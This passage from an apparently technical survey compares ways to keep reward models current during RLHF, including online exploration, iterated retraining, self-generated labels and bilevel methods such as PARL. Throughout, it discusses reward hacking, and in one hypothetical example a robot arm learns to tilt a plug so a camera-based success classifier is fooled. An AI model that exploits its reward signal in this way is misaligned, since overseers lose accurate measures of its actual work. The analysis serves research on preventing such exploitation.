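Choosing pairs by disagreement had mixed results for Christiano and colleagues, who used three complete reward models. Asghari and colleagues instead use 100 small networks that share nearly all their parameters and add less than 5% to the total. The quality of the uncertainty estimate probably matters a good deal. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Asghari and colleagues start from the language model itself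 and add a randomly initialised scoring part, so a better starting model might improve their selection rule.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Information-directed exploration is the method that matched offline training with a tenth of the labels (fewer than 20,000 instead of 200,000). The periodic and online methods also clearly beat offline training, though by less. However, the schedules differ in more than their timing:

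| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses for labelling come from | Starting model | Policy from the last round | Current policy | Current policy |
| Labelled pair | Random | Random | Random | Highest variance |
| Policy trains on | Random pairs | Random pairs | Labelled pairs and pairs with extreme scores | Labelled pairs and pairs with extreme scores |
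| Positive constant $\epsilon$ | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ only in which pair gets the label and in the networks that compute the score. Asghari and colleagues found that a larger scoring network didn't help the other methods, so the choice of pair explains most of the gap between these two columns. The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because online training gets labels for current behaviour but also trains the policy on more informative pairs and includes the constant that prevents collapse. Nobody has tested an offline version with those two additions.

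Choosing which pairs of responses to compare can help even when the policy doesn't change. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model. They chose pairs by *double Thompson sampling*, which randomly draws two reward functions that are plausible given the data and compares the responses that each scores highest. This reached a high level of performance with far fewer comparisons. Asghari and colleagues put the savings from active exploration at a factor of two to five in earlier research, which used a narrower range of prompts. If selection accounts for that much of the tenfold saving, a factor of two to five remains for everything else in the online method. This division is crude because some of the earlier methods also updated the policy along the way.

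The simulator is much larger than the policy, and Asghari and colleagues chose it so that its preferences would be complex enough to resemble people's. But the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so if the policy learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator, the win rate would go up. The simulator also chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which is exactly what the reward model assumes. People's choices fit the formula less well, so the same number of human labels may teach the reward model less.

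Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. They fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed ones grows as $n$ raised to the ratio of the two methods' exponents $b$. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at a million requires a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. A billion labels is also 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts, so the projection depends on the offline curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

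Other researchers can't easily check any of this. The prompts come from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to describe the algorithms in enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### Retraining every week with human labellers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used labels from real people, on a slower schedule, to train an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The reward models became less reliable at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a shortage of good responses in the data. They therefore retrained the reward models roughly once a week for about five weeks, collecting 22,000 comparisons in the process.

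Reinforcement learning made the policy's responses less varied, so crowdworkers talked to several versions of the policy at once. Even so, the comparisons became harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of the choices between responses from the original model, but only 67% of those between responses from the weekly models. Later labels therefore concern finer distinctions, and it may take more of them to improve the reward model.

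The final policy had more data and better training settings than earlier ones, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two policies. They trained the first policy's reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. They trained the second's on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between responses from the original model, responses from the weekly models, and responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of (usually) 16. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so fresh data helped even when the amount was equal. Some of the improvement may have come from the best-of-16 responses, though, which didn't require retraining a policy. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of the schedule.

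Retraining the reward model from scratch each round takes more total compute as the rounds get shorter. With eight equal rounds, the model trains on the first round's labels eight times, on the second round's seven times, and so on. In total, it processes 4.5 times as many comparisons as it would if it trained once at the end. With sixteen rounds, it processes 8.5 times as many.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

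Engineers who retrain in rounds have to decide which data, reward models and policies to carry forward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested these options over four rounds, with 1,000 new comparisons in each. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million or 160 million. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could move far from the starting model.

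In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round this no longer happened, whichever way Wolf and colleagues combined the data. This was true even when they trained the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement can't be due to the amount of data alone. But keeping all the comparisons, 4,000 for the last reward model, gave the best results. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds did only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so old comparisons seem to be useful mainly because they increase the amount of training data.

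Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping all the data. With the smaller models, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far did no better than using the newest one. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to keeping all the data.

The policy did best when it restarted from the starting model each round. When it continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its responses had lost their variety. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover.

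This may be less of a problem for joint training, even though joint training always continues from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues' policies took 6,000 training steps against a frozen reward model in each round, and had already overoptimised by the time new labels arrived. In Asghari and colleagues' online method, the policy takes two steps before the reward model changes again, so a new label can correct an error before the policy has moved far. The collapse without the positive constant suggests that frequent labels aren't always enough. Going back to the starting model also has a drawback, because the policy has to relearn everything in each round and can only get as far as one round allows. Most of Wolf and colleagues' methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them.

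### A theory of which responses to compare

Mathematicians use *regret* to measure how much a policy falls short while it learns. Suppose that in each of $T$ rounds the policy produces two responses, a person compares them, and the reward model and policy are updated. A policy's value is its true average reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the best possible policy's value and the current policy's value.

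To keep regret low, an algorithm has to try responses whose reward is uncertain. The standard approach is *optimism*, which treats an uncertain response as if its reward were near the top of the plausible range. This works when trying a response reveals its reward, but a comparison only reveals the difference between two rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how optimism can fail when the feedback consists of comparisons.

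In their first example, there are three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, their advantage over the good one is still unknown, so an optimistic algorithm assumes it is as large as possible. The policy then writes almost nothing but the two bad responses, and comparing them with each other gives no information about the good one. There is at least a 16% chance that this continues for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward that the algorithm considers possible. That is about 11,000 rounds when $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, and 243 million when it is 20.

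Other algorithms compare each new response with one from the fixed starting model. This fails if the starting model nearly always writes something bad, because almost every new response then wins and the comparisons don't show which of two good responses is better.

Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, so the opponent improves during training. They prove that the regret is then at most

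$$\left(\tau + \kappa^{\beta}\, T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}\right) \times \text{a polynomial in } A,\ r_{\max} \text{ and } \log T,$$

up to a constant factor, where $A$ is the number of possible responses. The numbers $\tau$ and $\kappa$ describe the starting model. If people favour one response over another by odds of at least $\tau$ to 1, the starting model must not make the better response more than $\kappa$ times rarer than the worse one. The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that there is only one prompt.

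Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per round, which shrinks as $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$. Halving this average takes $2^{\beta+2}$ times as many comparisons, or 4.3 times as many at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8 times as many at $\beta = 1$. Under earlier guarantees, four times as many were enough, but those guarantees included factors that grow exponentially with quantities such as $r_{\max}/\beta$. Li and Yan conjecture that removing those factors unavoidably slows the rate, but whether their rate is the best possible remains open.

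For a language model, $A$ is the number of texts it could write, which is so large that the bound gives no useful estimate of how many labels to buy. The examples are more helpful because they show that the relevant uncertainty is about the difference between two responses. Asghari and colleagues' selection rule measures this uncertainty. It also avoids the problem in the first example, because it doesn't steer the policy towards uncertain responses. But it can only pick from the 16 responses the policy has just written, and a response with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being written appears in fewer than 2% of such sets.

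### People in the training loop

If a person takes one minute to compare two responses, 200,000 comparisons take about 3,300 hours and 20,000 take about 330. But the online method needs 64 new labels before each of about 300 successive updates. A single labeller would leave expensive hardware idle for an hour between updates, and even with 64 labellers working at once, each update would have to wait for the slowest. Running the processes in parallel, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the wait, but each label then applies to responses from a slightly older policy. Weekly retraining also avoids it, but uses labels that are up to a week old.

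Quality control also takes time. About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. The researchers chose them for how well they wrote in the conversations and didn't filter them by how often their choices matched the researchers' own. When the researchers checked later, agreement was about 63%, compared with 77% for Stiennon and colleagues' closely supervised labellers. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, because nobody expected them to check facts. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches because of problems like this. In joint training, engineers could inspect each label before using it, but the labels would then be older.

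When Bai and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of 16 responses, the chat became slower, so they raised the crowdworkers' pay to compensate. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated rounds of human labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming. Dong, Xiong and colleagues consider fresh human labels usually infeasible for open-source groups with limited resources. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), they therefore replace the labellers with a preference model trained on public comparisons.

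## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Dong and colleagues' substitute for human labellers is a learned model that stays fixed while the policy changes, so it can become unreliable on new behaviour, like any other frozen reward model. Engineers can instead keep training the reward model during the run, using labels that a program produces. The program must base its labels on something, such as a known correct answer, comparisons that people made earlier, or the assumption that training has improved the policy. That basis determines which of the reward model's errors the labels can correct.

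### Labels from known answers

If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can look for that answer in the policy's solution. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested one such program, Math-Verify, on 1,098 solutions. It accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. But it also rejected 204 correct solutions, more than a quarter of all its rejections, often because the answer was in an unusual format. Its acceptances are therefore much more reliable than its rejections, and Cooper uses them to train a reward model alongside the policy:

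1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. The reward model reads the problem, the known answer and each solution, and gives the solution a score. The policy trains on these scores.
3. The training program picks one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts, at random.
4. An assistant language model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts it, the assistant tries again.
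5. The reward model trains on the pair, with the correct solution as the preferred one.

If Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 solutions, the reward model skips that problem. The assistant was the same small model that the policy started from, so it added no extra knowledge. People didn't label the reward model's original training data either. Eleven language models wrote solutions, and Hong and colleagues kept the 58,700 on which Math-Verify and another language model gave the same verdict.

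They compared Cooper with two other rewards, Math-Verify's verdict alone and the same reward model without updates. The figures are average accuracies on five maths tests:

| Reward | Qwen policy (1.5 billion parameters) | Llama policy (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

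The published average for the Qwen policy with the fixed reward model is 38.91%, but the five scores it should summarize average 29.17%. By either figure, the policy was much worse after training than before. Around step 120, its reward jumped to almost 1 and its test accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed within about half a point of 89.7%.

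Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse. But Cooper scored only about half a point higher than Math-Verify alone, which could easily be chance. Anyone with the known answers can get nearly the same result without a reward model.

It is also unclear why the updates worked. The negatives are edited versions of correct solutions, not the policy's own failures, so text that the policy finds to fool the reward model becomes a negative only if the assistant happens to write something similar. Perhaps the frequent updates change the reward model's errors before the policy can learn to exploit any one of them, although Su and colleagues' video generator collapsed despite frequent updates. Hong and colleagues didn't test a fixed reward model trained beforehand on the same number of extra pairs, so the benefit may come partly from the additional data.

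*RL Tango* (2025) uses known answers to train a *verifier*, a language model that judges each step of a solution in writing and then gives an overall verdict. The verifier gets a reward when its verdict agrees with a check of the solution's final answer against the known answer. It takes one training step for every three that the policy takes. The policy gets a reward for a correct final answer. It also gets $1/K$ for each of the $K$ steps in its solution that the verifier calls correct and $-1/K$ for each of the others, but these step rewards have a smaller weight than the final-answer reward.

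At first, this verifier learned to label every solution incorrect, because most early solutions were wrong and that label was usually right. The remedy was to weight each training example by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class. With 200 wrong solutions and 50 correct ones, each correct solution counts twice as much as a wrong one, and the wrong solutions' share of the total weight falls from 80% to 67%.

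After 200 policy updates, average accuracy on five maths tests was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for the same algorithm with only the final-answer reward. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more of the 30 problems. The verifier also learned to find faulty steps without training on labels for individual steps. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of this skill, while a general-purpose model of the same size and family scored 32.6.

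*RL Tango* also includes a run with a frozen verifier, on a toy task of joining the last letters of words. The policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps and ended up worse than one trained without a verifier. However, the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the result shows that bad feedback on reasoning steps does harm, but an accurate verifier might have worked well without updates.

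### Giving old comparisons new weights

A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to check against. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go back to the comparisons that trained the original reward model. A reward model that can't fit all of them should at least fit those that resemble what the policy writes now. Ackermann and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each comparison by an *importance weight*:

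$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)\,\rho(y_2\mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model, which wrote both responses, and $\pi$ is the current policy. With enough data, the weighted average loss on the old comparisons equals the average loss on comparisons between the policy's own responses. The old labels remain valid because a person's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

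Suppose 1% of the starting model's summaries are long but 60% of the policy's are. On average, a comparison between two long summaries gets a weight of 60 × 60 = 3,600. A comparison between a long summary and a short one gets about 24, and a comparison between two short summaries gets 0.16. Only about two of 20,000 old comparisons would be between two long summaries, yet they would carry 36% of the total weight. One careless label could largely determine which long summaries the reward model prefers.

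Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error, and this bound is proportional to the largest weight. With most standard models, the bound shrinks as the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many comparisons.

To avoid this problem, they flatten the weights. They divide the new probability by a mixture of 90% of the old probability and 10% of the new one, instead of the old probability alone, and raise the result to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023. Weights can fall somewhat further below 1, to 0.90 for a pair of responses that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely. These weights are so close to equal that they can hardly account for a large improvement by themselves.

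The method also resets some of the policy's training machinery and changes the KL penalty. After each reward model update, the penalty ties the policy to its latest version instead of the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts in single runs on a summarisation task, in which a larger reward model provided the original labels and judged the summaries against human-written ones:

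| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model | 59.6% |
| Resets only | 60.0% |
| New KL penalty only | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reward model update | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reward model updates | 71.7% |

With one update, the new KL penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained. The updates seem to add something, particularly the second, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't test updates with equal weights. Just training another reward model on the same data may help, because its errors will differ somewhat from those the policy has learned to exploit.

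The overall improvement is more certain. Over three runs, the average win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The two updates lengthened the whole run from 549 minutes to 653.

Even ideal weights can't help in some situations:

- *The data contain no examples of the behaviour.* A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the weights always exist in theory. But if none of the old comparisons includes a certain kind of response, there is nothing to give more weight to.
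- *The reward model can already fit everything.* With unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to match people's preferences everywhere would end up the same with or without the weights. They matter when it has to make compromises.
- *The labels are wrong.* A larger weight on a mistaken comparison teaches the mistake more strongly.
- *Nobody knows how likely the old responses were.* The formula needs $\rho$, which is rarely available for public collections of responses from many models.

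*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps training the reward model on the old comparisons while also training it to represent the policy's new, unlabelled responses like the old ones. This method doesn't need $\rho$. The paper reports faster policy training and better results on a separate test. The method assumes that what people liked in the old responses also makes the new ones good. If the policy has developed a new fault, making the representations more alike could hide that fault from the reward model.

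### Treating the newer answer as the better one

If policy training works, the updated policy should usually write better answers than the previous version. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this expectation to label pairs of answers. They first train the policy against the current reward model. The versions from before and after this training then answer the same prompts, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs, with the newer version's answer labeled as better. The policy then trains against the updated reward model.

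Many of these labels will be wrong, so Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the previous reward model scores the newer answer lower by more than one standard deviation. They also save the policy every 50 training steps and keep the version that beats the previous policy most often on 2,000 prompts. If that version wins less than 60% of the time, training stops. Because the previous reward model is also used to compare the policies, both safeguards can detect a policy that has failed to raise its reward, but not one that has raised it by exploiting an error in that model.

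A short calculation shows how little new information such labels may contain. Suppose the policy update has a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$, and reaches the best possible result. The new policy $\pi_t$ is then proportional to $\pi_{t-1}\,e^{r_{t-1}/\beta}$, where $r_{t-1}$ is the old reward. The reward model next learns to score answers from $\pi_t$ above answers from $\pi_{t-1}$. By the formula that Ma and colleagues proved for such pairs, its ideal score is

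$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}} + \text{constant} = \frac{r_{t-1}}{\beta} + \text{another constant},$$

where the constants can differ between prompts. The new reward model would rank any two answers to a prompt exactly as the old one did, errors included. Shi and colleagues offer a proof that both models keep improving, but it assumes that the labels are unbiased, which is the point in doubt.

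So in practice, any improvement has to come from somewhere else. One source is the policy, a Llama model that already had abilities before this training. Another is a rule against long answers. The policy learns to imitate the shortest answer that the reward model scores above average, rather than the highest-scoring one. This passes the engineers' preference for short answers to the policy, and through the policy to the labels.

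The method improved both models over two policy updates with a reward model update between them. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own and the score adjusts for length, the policy's score rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Similar policy training with an unchanged reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts for the policy. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of that gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the original policy was strongest at reasoning, so its progress there produced better labels.

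These results came from mixing the new pairs with others that the original reward model had labelled. Without the new pairs, the policy's AlpacaEval score was 6.3 points lower, so the newer-is-better labels helped.

*Reward learning on policy*, which Lang, Huang and Li introduced in 2024, relies on agreement among the policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues couldn't find public code for it, so they wrote their own version. The policy answers each prompt ten times, and a separate language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four answers, the program labels an answer from that group as better than an answer from another group.

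This method trusts the most common answer, but all the answers come from the same policy, so a mistake the policy makes six times out of ten becomes the preferred answer. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the method did worse than a fixed reward model in three of four comparisons (by 5 to 8 points) and slightly better in the fourth. The original code might do better.

### One network for both jobs

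A reward model that shares its parameters with the policy changes whenever the policy does. Ziegler and colleagues' shared network failed because it had too few labels for learning to score, with at least 33 writing episodes for every labelled sample. Training less on the labels might have reduced overfitting, but the updates for writing could then have made the network worse at scoring.

Lu and colleagues' *URPO*, which trains one model both to answer and to judge, mixes three kinds of task in its training data:

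- For recorded human preferences, the model judges the responses and earns a reward for agreeing with people.
- For problems with known answers, it earns a reward for a correct solution.
- For open-ended instructions, it writes several answers, judges them itself and trains on its own scores.

Each update can draw on all three, so the model is trained to judge throughout the run and writes a new judgement each time it returns to an old comparison. This simpler system did slightly better than one with a separate reward model. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, it scored 44.84 rather than 42.24 on AlpacaEval, and 35.66 rather than 32.66 on a set of reasoning tests.

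Some methods share only part of a network, like *CORE*, whose reward head uses the video generator's own features. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, apply a similar idea to language models. They feed the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a response, into the part of the reward model that calculates the score, so the score can adjust as the policy changes. They report that the hidden states correlate with human preferences. That correlation might weaken once the policy trains on these scores, because the policy could raise its score by changing its hidden states without writing better text.

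*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model altogether. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right).$$

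DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The ratio between the policy's probabilities and the starting model's serves as the reward, so the reward can't lag behind the policy. But DPO doesn't create new labels, so if the comparisons are all old, they still contain no judgements of what the policy has since begun to write.

In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, DPO did much worse than reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model when the policy had 1 billion parameters (43.7% against 62.9%). It did better with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but each of those comparisons is a single run. DPO also got worse with longer training. A reward model may still be useful when fresh labels are available, since Asghari and colleagues found that training directly on the labels did much worse than their full online method.

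### When the policy and the reward model share a mistake

A reward model that learns from the policy's own output can reinforce the policy's mistakes. Suppose a success classifier relies on whether the camera shows a gap between plug and socket, and the robot arm learns to tilt the plug so that the gap faces away from the camera. If a program then labels newer attempts as better than older ones, the tilted plugs become examples of success. The classifier becomes more confident that they are successes and the arm produces more of them, so the reward rises even though the plug still isn't seated.

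A frozen classifier would make this mistake too, but its error would stay the same size. Labels from inside the loop can make the error larger and can overwrite knowledge that once contradicted it. How serious the danger is depends on what information reaches the labels from outside:

| Source of the new training signal | Outside check | Shared mistake that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution and a rewritten, wrong one | Known answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
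| A verifier's overall verdict | Known answer | Wrong judgements of individual steps |
| Old comparisons with new weights | Earlier judgements | Errors on responses unlike any in the old data |
| Newer answer preferred to older | None, apart from the rule against long answers | Most things that the original reward model overrates |
| Most common answer preferred to others | None | Any mistake that the policy makes often |
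| One model judging its own open-ended answers | None on those prompts; human preferences and known answers on others | A false belief that affects both answering and judging |

Cooper's results fit this pattern, since the reward model's accuracy on a separate test held steady while its labels came from known answers. *RL Tango* has a weaker check on the verifier's judgements of individual steps, and it gradually reduces the weight of those judgements in the policy's reward to 0.001, partly to limit exploitation. It is unclear how far *URPO*'s training on human preferences and maths problems corrects the model's judgement of its own advice or stories, for example.

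In a longer run with almost no outside check, Shi and colleagues split the prompts into four parts and updated the policy four times. The policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.7% after the first update to 44.9% after the third, then fell to 40.3% after the fourth. But the previous reward model still preferred the fourth policy to the third in 57.7% of cases. That was below the 60% threshold, which stopped the training at the right point. They based the threshold on the 63.5% win rate in the first update, and it might not detect a decline with other models or data.

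Their main policy's accuracy also fell on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. It dropped from 75.2% to 70.7%, while GPT-4 rated the policy's answers more highly and the reward model improved on reasoning questions. Similar training with a fixed reward model lowered accuracy slightly further, to 69.7%, so updating the reward model didn't cause the decline. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the choice of training prompts. Neither the filter nor the choice of saved versions used the known answers, so neither could detect the decline.

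Researchers could detect such problems with a small number of human judgements, even if there are far too few to train a reward model. With 400 comparisons between two versions of a policy, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to distinguish a true win rate of 57.7% from an even split. At one minute per comparison, one person could make all 400 in less than seven hours.

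## Joint training as two nested optimisation problems

When an update lowers the reward model's score for tilted plugs, the robot arm learns to tilt fewer of them, and the next batch of recordings contains fewer tilted plugs to label. The reward model therefore partly determines its own training data. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods such as PEBBLE train the reward model on the wrong objective because they ignore this effect, and it formulates joint training as one optimisation problem inside another.

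Let $\phi$ stand for the parameters of the reward model. The *inner problem* is to find the best policy for a given reward, here with the usual KL penalty:

$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The *outer problem* is to choose $\phi$ so that the reward model predicts people's judgements of that policy's behaviour:

$$\min_\phi\; F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{A,B\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\ell_\phi(A,B)\big],$$

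where $\ell_\phi(A,B)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair, averaged over the answers that people might give. The parameters $\phi$ affect $F$ through the loss and also through the policy that produces the pairs. In sequential training the pairs come from the starting model, so $\phi$ affects only the loss.

### The term that alternation leaves out

The outer loss is a sum over all possible pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by its probability $\pi_\phi(A)\,\pi_\phi(B)$. Applying the product rule to this sum gives the total gradient:

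$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\,\ell_\phi(A,B)\big]}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi(A,B)\,\nabla_\phi\log\big(\pi_\phi(A)\,\pi_\phi(B)\big)\big]}_{\text{data term}}.$$

The direct term measures how a change in the reward model affects its loss on the current data. The data term measures how the same change affects the policy, and therefore which pairs appear in the data.

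Simple alternation collects pairs from the current policy, treats them as fixed, and takes a step to reduce the loss on them, so it uses the direct term and omits the data term. Christiano and colleagues, PEBBLE, and Asghari and colleagues' online method all update their reward models this way. Adding the data term makes the training algorithm account for the policy's response, which is different from an agent planning to change its own reward.

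### A worked example with two responses

Suppose the policy can write only two responses, A and B, the starting model writes them equally often, and $\beta = 1$. Let $g$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The best policy then writes A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p).$$

At $g = 0$ the slope is 1/4, so raising the gap by 0.1 raises the probability of A by about 0.025, from 50% to 52.5%. If the policy draws both members of each pair independently, the share of pairs with two copies of A rises from 25% to 27.6%, and the share with two copies of B falls from 25% to 22.6%. The share of mixed pairs stays at almost exactly 50%, but it falls as the gap grows, reaching 18% at $g = 2.2$.

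Now suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time. The reward model predicts this correctly when $g = \ln 9$, or 2.20. On a mixed pair, its expected loss falls from 0.69 at $g = 0$ to 0.33 at $g = 2.20$. On two copies of the same response, the prediction is always 50% and the loss is always 0.69. The two terms of the gradient are then as follows, where a negative total means that training raises the gap:

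| Gap $g$ | Share of A | Mixed pairs | Direct term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.200 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 1.00 | 73% | 39% | −0.066 | +0.051 | −0.016 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 37% | −0.056 | +0.056 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 18% | 0 | +0.053 | +0.053 |

Alternation stops at 2.20, where the reward model correctly predicts 90%. The total gradient stops at 1.10, where the reward model predicts 75% and the policy writes B, the worse response, a quarter of the time. The reward model can predict better than chance only on mixed pairs, so it can lower its average loss by getting the policy to keep writing B.

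The data term therefore doesn't always improve the result. If the program discards identical pairs, the data term in this example is zero and both methods reach 2.20. With more than two responses, the term is nonzero again and favours rewards that lead the policy to produce pairs whose outcome is easy to predict, whether or not the responses are good.

The data term is more clearly useful when the outer objective depends on the policy's behaviour, which Chakraborty and colleagues' formulation also allows. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a 10-by-10 grid on which an agent earns more reward the closer it is to a goal. The outer problem is to place the goal near the centre while making the agent favour moves down and to the right. The direct term depends only on the goal's distance from the centre, so the agent's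 moves affect the goal's position only through the data term.

### PARL: how the policy would respond

Outside such small examples, the data term is hard to calculate because it requires the derivative of a fully trained policy with respect to the reward model's parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues obtain it by *implicit differentiation*. Let $V$ be the policy's expected reward and $\theta$ its parameters. At the inner optimum, the slope of $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. If $\phi$ changes slightly, $\theta$ has to change by just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

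$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}.$$

In the two-response example, if $\theta$ is the log-odds of writing A and we subtract the KL penalty from $V$, the slope is $p(1-p)(g-\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta = g$. At that point both second derivatives have size $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is 1 and the log-odds move one for one with the gap. This agrees with the closed-form policy.

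PARL's algorithm takes $K$ policy-gradient steps, calculates these second derivatives for the resulting policy, and takes one step on the reward model along the total gradient. It has to invert the *Hessian*, a matrix with a row and a column for every policy parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has 49 quintillion entries.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the squared size of the total gradient, averaged over $T$ reward updates, is at most a constant divided by $T$. The reward model therefore approaches a *stationary point*, where small changes no longer reduce the outer loss. This may not be the best stationary point. In the two-response example, a run starting from $g = 0$ would approach the distorted gap of 1.10. The proof assumes smooth rewards and policies, a unique inner optimum, and a Hessian whose eigenvalues stay away from zero. It also assumes exact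 derivatives, so it gives no estimate of how many human labels the method needs.

In tests on a simulated walker and two robot-arm tasks, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE and an extension of it called SURF. After half a million steps, PARL's agent could open a door while PEBBLE's was stuck. The preferences came from programs designed to make some human-like mistakes. Both PEBBLE and SURF use alternation, so the experiments measure an improvement on that approach and provide little evidence about the gain over sequential training.

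### AIHF: demonstrations and preferences in one stage

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use an outer objective that avoids the Hessian. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns from comparisons only. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), fits one reward model to both:

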